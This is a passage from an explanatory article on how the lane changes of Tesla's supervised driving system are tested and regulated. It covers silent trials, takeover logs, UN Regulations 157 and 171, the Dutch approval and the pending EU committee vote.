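A silent trial runs a new policy in the background while a human or an older version drives. The new policy receives live sensor data and plans a trajectory but doesn't control the car, so engineers can see where it would have changed lanes in real traffic without putting anyone at risk.

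The most informative moments are those when the policy would have changed lanes but the driver stayed in the lane. Disagreement alone isn't a fault, but engineers can apply the earlier measures of forced braking and necessity to the planned change.

Engineers have to group these plans before counting them. Over five seconds, a policy may produce 180 plans to overtake the same lorry, but they represent one intended lane change. If the plans alternate between lanes in that time, engineers can record the switching, which a count of completed lane changes would miss.

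A silent trial is still an open-loop test, so steering errors can't build up and the driver behind never reacts to a signal or a cut-in. Silent trials are therefore good for finding needless or badly timed lane-change plans, but engineers need closed-loop tests to find out how the car would carry them out.

### Takeover logs

Once the policy controls the car, takeovers provide some of the missing evidence. A driver may take over to prevent a collision, to stop an illegal or pointless lane change, or to stop for coffee, and a count of takeovers doesn't separate these reasons. A useful log would include the planned lane, the signals, the surrounding traffic and the driver's inputs for several seconds before and after the takeover, like the timelines that NHTSA requested in PE25012. Engineers could then replay the scene in a simulator without the takeover and see whether the lane change would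 have ended safely.

Tesla tested the system on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. A test failed if the safety driver had to take over for safety or to obey the law, and passed otherwise. The system passed more than 99 per cent of over 230,000 tests at places such as junctions and crossings, and Tesla reports no safety-critical events.

No category covers lane changes specifically. The closest are probably highway exits, where drivers intervened in 51 of 861 tests, and avoiding bus lanes, where they intervened in 95 of 1,329. Tesla doesn't say how many of these interventions involved a late or wrong lane change. It also counted only interventions inside the predefined scenarios, so neither a takeover during an odd lane change between two junctions nor a needless change that the driver tolerated would affect the score.

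The number of takeovers also depends on the drivers. Tesla trains its European test drivers to intervene as little as possible, while a nervous customer might cancel every unexpected lane change. A falling takeover rate can mean that the software has improved or that drivers have become complacent. Tesla points out that collisions per mile fell on most types of road from 2024 to 2025 while takeovers became rarer, which favours the first explanation. The exception was major collisions on highways, which rose by 17 per cent, though chance could easily explain that increase.

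### UN Regulations 157 and 171

Two UN regulations govern lane changes, and they divide responsibility between the driver and the car differently. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, where the car drives itself and the person inside need not watch the road until the car asks them to take over. Since January 2023 it has allowed these cars to change lanes and to travel at up to 130 km/h. The car has to judge the gap in traffic alone, because the person inside might not be watching.

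Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, under the name "driver control assistance systems". It sets the critical distance and the limit on sideways acceleration described earlier. Its rules are also stricter for manoeuvres the system initiates than for those the driver requests, because the driver may not expect a manoeuvre the system initiates.

Tesla's requests for exemptions show where its system conflicts with the 01 series of amendments to Regulation 171:

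- On highways and on other roads, the system would start manoeuvres without asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, provided that the car could monitor them visually.
- It would start manoeuvres even if the car had detected an inattentive driver or was already warning one.
- It could exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration.
- In some cases, it could exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

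The request about inattentive drivers is the most relevant to unexpected lane changes, because the rule it would set aside stops the car from starting a manoeuvre when the driver is least likely to notice. Tesla's main evidence is that only 2.5 per cent of lane changes followed a warning. That shows the rule would seldom apply, but not that lane changes after a warning are safe. A better test would compare the rates of collisions and late takeovers in the 13 million lane changes that followed a warning with those in the other 500 million.

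Tesla says that its system's sideways acceleration already "rarely exceeds the regulatory threshold". In North America, it reached 3 m/s² about once every 4.4 km outside highways, which is less than half as often as with human drivers but not rare. Many of these cases may be ordinary turns and roundabouts. On European highways, where lane changes matter more, the test cars reached 3 m/s² only about once every 217 km.

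### Why Tesla says the rules don't fit

Tesla gives three reasons for the exemptions. It says that the system's neural network learned from human driving and plans by "continuous probabilistic optimization", so it is incompatible with deterministic, rule-based regulation. It also says that Regulation 171 prevents the system from making intuitive and safe moves, and that the limits on where and how drivers can use the system discourage them from adopting a safer product.

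The argument about neural networks is the weakest, because an inspector can measure a minimum gap no matter what software chose the lane. Nobody can read a network's weights and confirm that it will always leave enough room, but that justifies more testing rather than a looser limit. The argument about adoption is stronger if the system reduces collisions, so it depends on the quality of the evidence.

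None of Tesla's summarised requests mentions the gap to the vehicle behind, so the minimum distance should still apply.

### The Dutch approval

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle or component before manufacturers can sell it. On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system for use in the Netherlands under Article 39. According to RDW's April explanation, drivers may take their hands off the wheel if they watch the road and can take over immediately.

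RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, describes its checks. Over more than 18 months, the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs with its own equipment. The testing took over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe, assessed how Tesla collected its data and had its own experts review the statistics.

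This is much more than accepting the manufacturer's word. But 1,000 clean runs can only show that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, so their value depends on choosing difficult situations. RDW gives no results for lane changes and says it can't always release details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. According to Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026), Tesla had asked to keep the European safety file sealed.

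RDW and Tesla also rely on different comparisons. RDW says it compared European test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system. Tesla's lane-change collision figures come from North America, and RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. Those figures are therefore indirect evidence about the European version.

The authority has also softened its general claim slightly. In April it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict driver monitoring, but in June it called the system "at least as safe".

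By June, nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. European customers driving manually would average about 13 minor and 4 major collisions over that distance. Having no collisions of either kind would be impressive, but RDW doesn't define "relevant incidents" or say whether the system was engaged for the whole distance.

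After approval, RDW requires monthly reports instead of the usual annual ones. Tesla must also clear significant updates with RDW beforehand, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). An update that RDW approved on 16 November warns drivers earlier when their attention lapses during a manoeuvre, as Lautier reports in *Tesla FSD*. Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. The earlier warnings partly address the problem of lane changes that start while the driver is looking away.

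### The safety council's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, opposes the way Europe is handling the approval. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), a letter of 30 April to the European Commission, it says research has found no convincing evidence of a safety benefit beyond that of mandatory features such as emergency braking. It also cites the American investigations into Tesla's system and a finding by US crash investigators that overreliance on assisted driving contributed to two fatal crashes. Those crashes involved Ford's BlueCruise, so they are evidence about supervision in general, not about Tesla's lane changes.

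The council sent RDW nine questions. Several are directly relevant to lane changes, including how quickly drivers react with their hands off the wheel and how RDW assessed overconfidence that develops over weeks or months. The council also asked whether the parts of the system that don't conflict with Regulation 171 had met the regulation's requirements. A clear yes from RDW would confirm that the minimum gap still applies.

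ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* reproduces a post from 21 April, eleven days after the approval, in which a Dutch user says the car ignored a solid white line and "randomly switched lanes". One post without logs isn't enough to establish why the car moved or how often this happens. But if the car signalled and hit nothing, this illegal and apparently pointless move would count as a clean lane change under Tesla's method.

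ETSC also objects to the procedure. National representatives vote on Article 39 exemptions in a closed committee. If they authorise one, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the underlying rules, in this case Regulation 171. A decision about one company's product could therefore lead to rules that let every manufacturer offer hands-off, system-initiated lane changes in cities. ETSC wants public discussion first, and supports a call by Britain and Japan to pause work on the regulation while evidence accumulates.

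### The vote in December 2026

The committee discussed the Dutch request in June and October without voting. Its agenda for 15 December lists the request "with possible vote", so members may still postpone a decision. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

Twelve member states, including the Netherlands, already allow the system, but they have only 28.6 per cent of the EU's population, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Germany's transport ministry supports European approval, and on 4 December France said it would vote in favour, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026). If all fourteen voted yes, they would represent 62.4 per cent of the population, so Tesla would still need at least one more country. States that recognised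 the Dutch approval are not obliged to vote for a European one.

In July, France called the safety guarantees insufficient. It changed its position after road tests with two cars and modifications it had requested from Tesla. Lautier notes that the minister has described neither the test protocol nor the modifications, so outsiders can't tell whether lane changes played any part in the decision.

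Much of the political dispute has concerned speed. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that Sweden's transport administration opposed approval unless Tesla removed a setting that lets drivers exceed the speed limit. Tesla and Germany agreed to cap the excess at 10 per cent, down from as much as 50. According to the Danish road authority, cited in the same article, a rejection would mean that the Dutch approval lapsed after six months and the national approvals based on it ended.

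### American and Chinese rules

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can release driver-assistance updates without prior approval. The regulator checks vehicles once they are in use, so it may learn of a lane-change fault in an update only from crashes and complaints, as with the incidents behind PE25012. By then, the American fleet could have made millions of lane changes with the new version. European pre-approval can stop a faulty update before it reaches customers, but only if the authority's tests expose the fault.

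China also approves some automated cars in advance, including the two Level 3 models mentioned earlier. Their approval is more like approval under Regulation 157 than under the rules for supervised systems. Tesla lists China among the countries where its Level 2 system is available.
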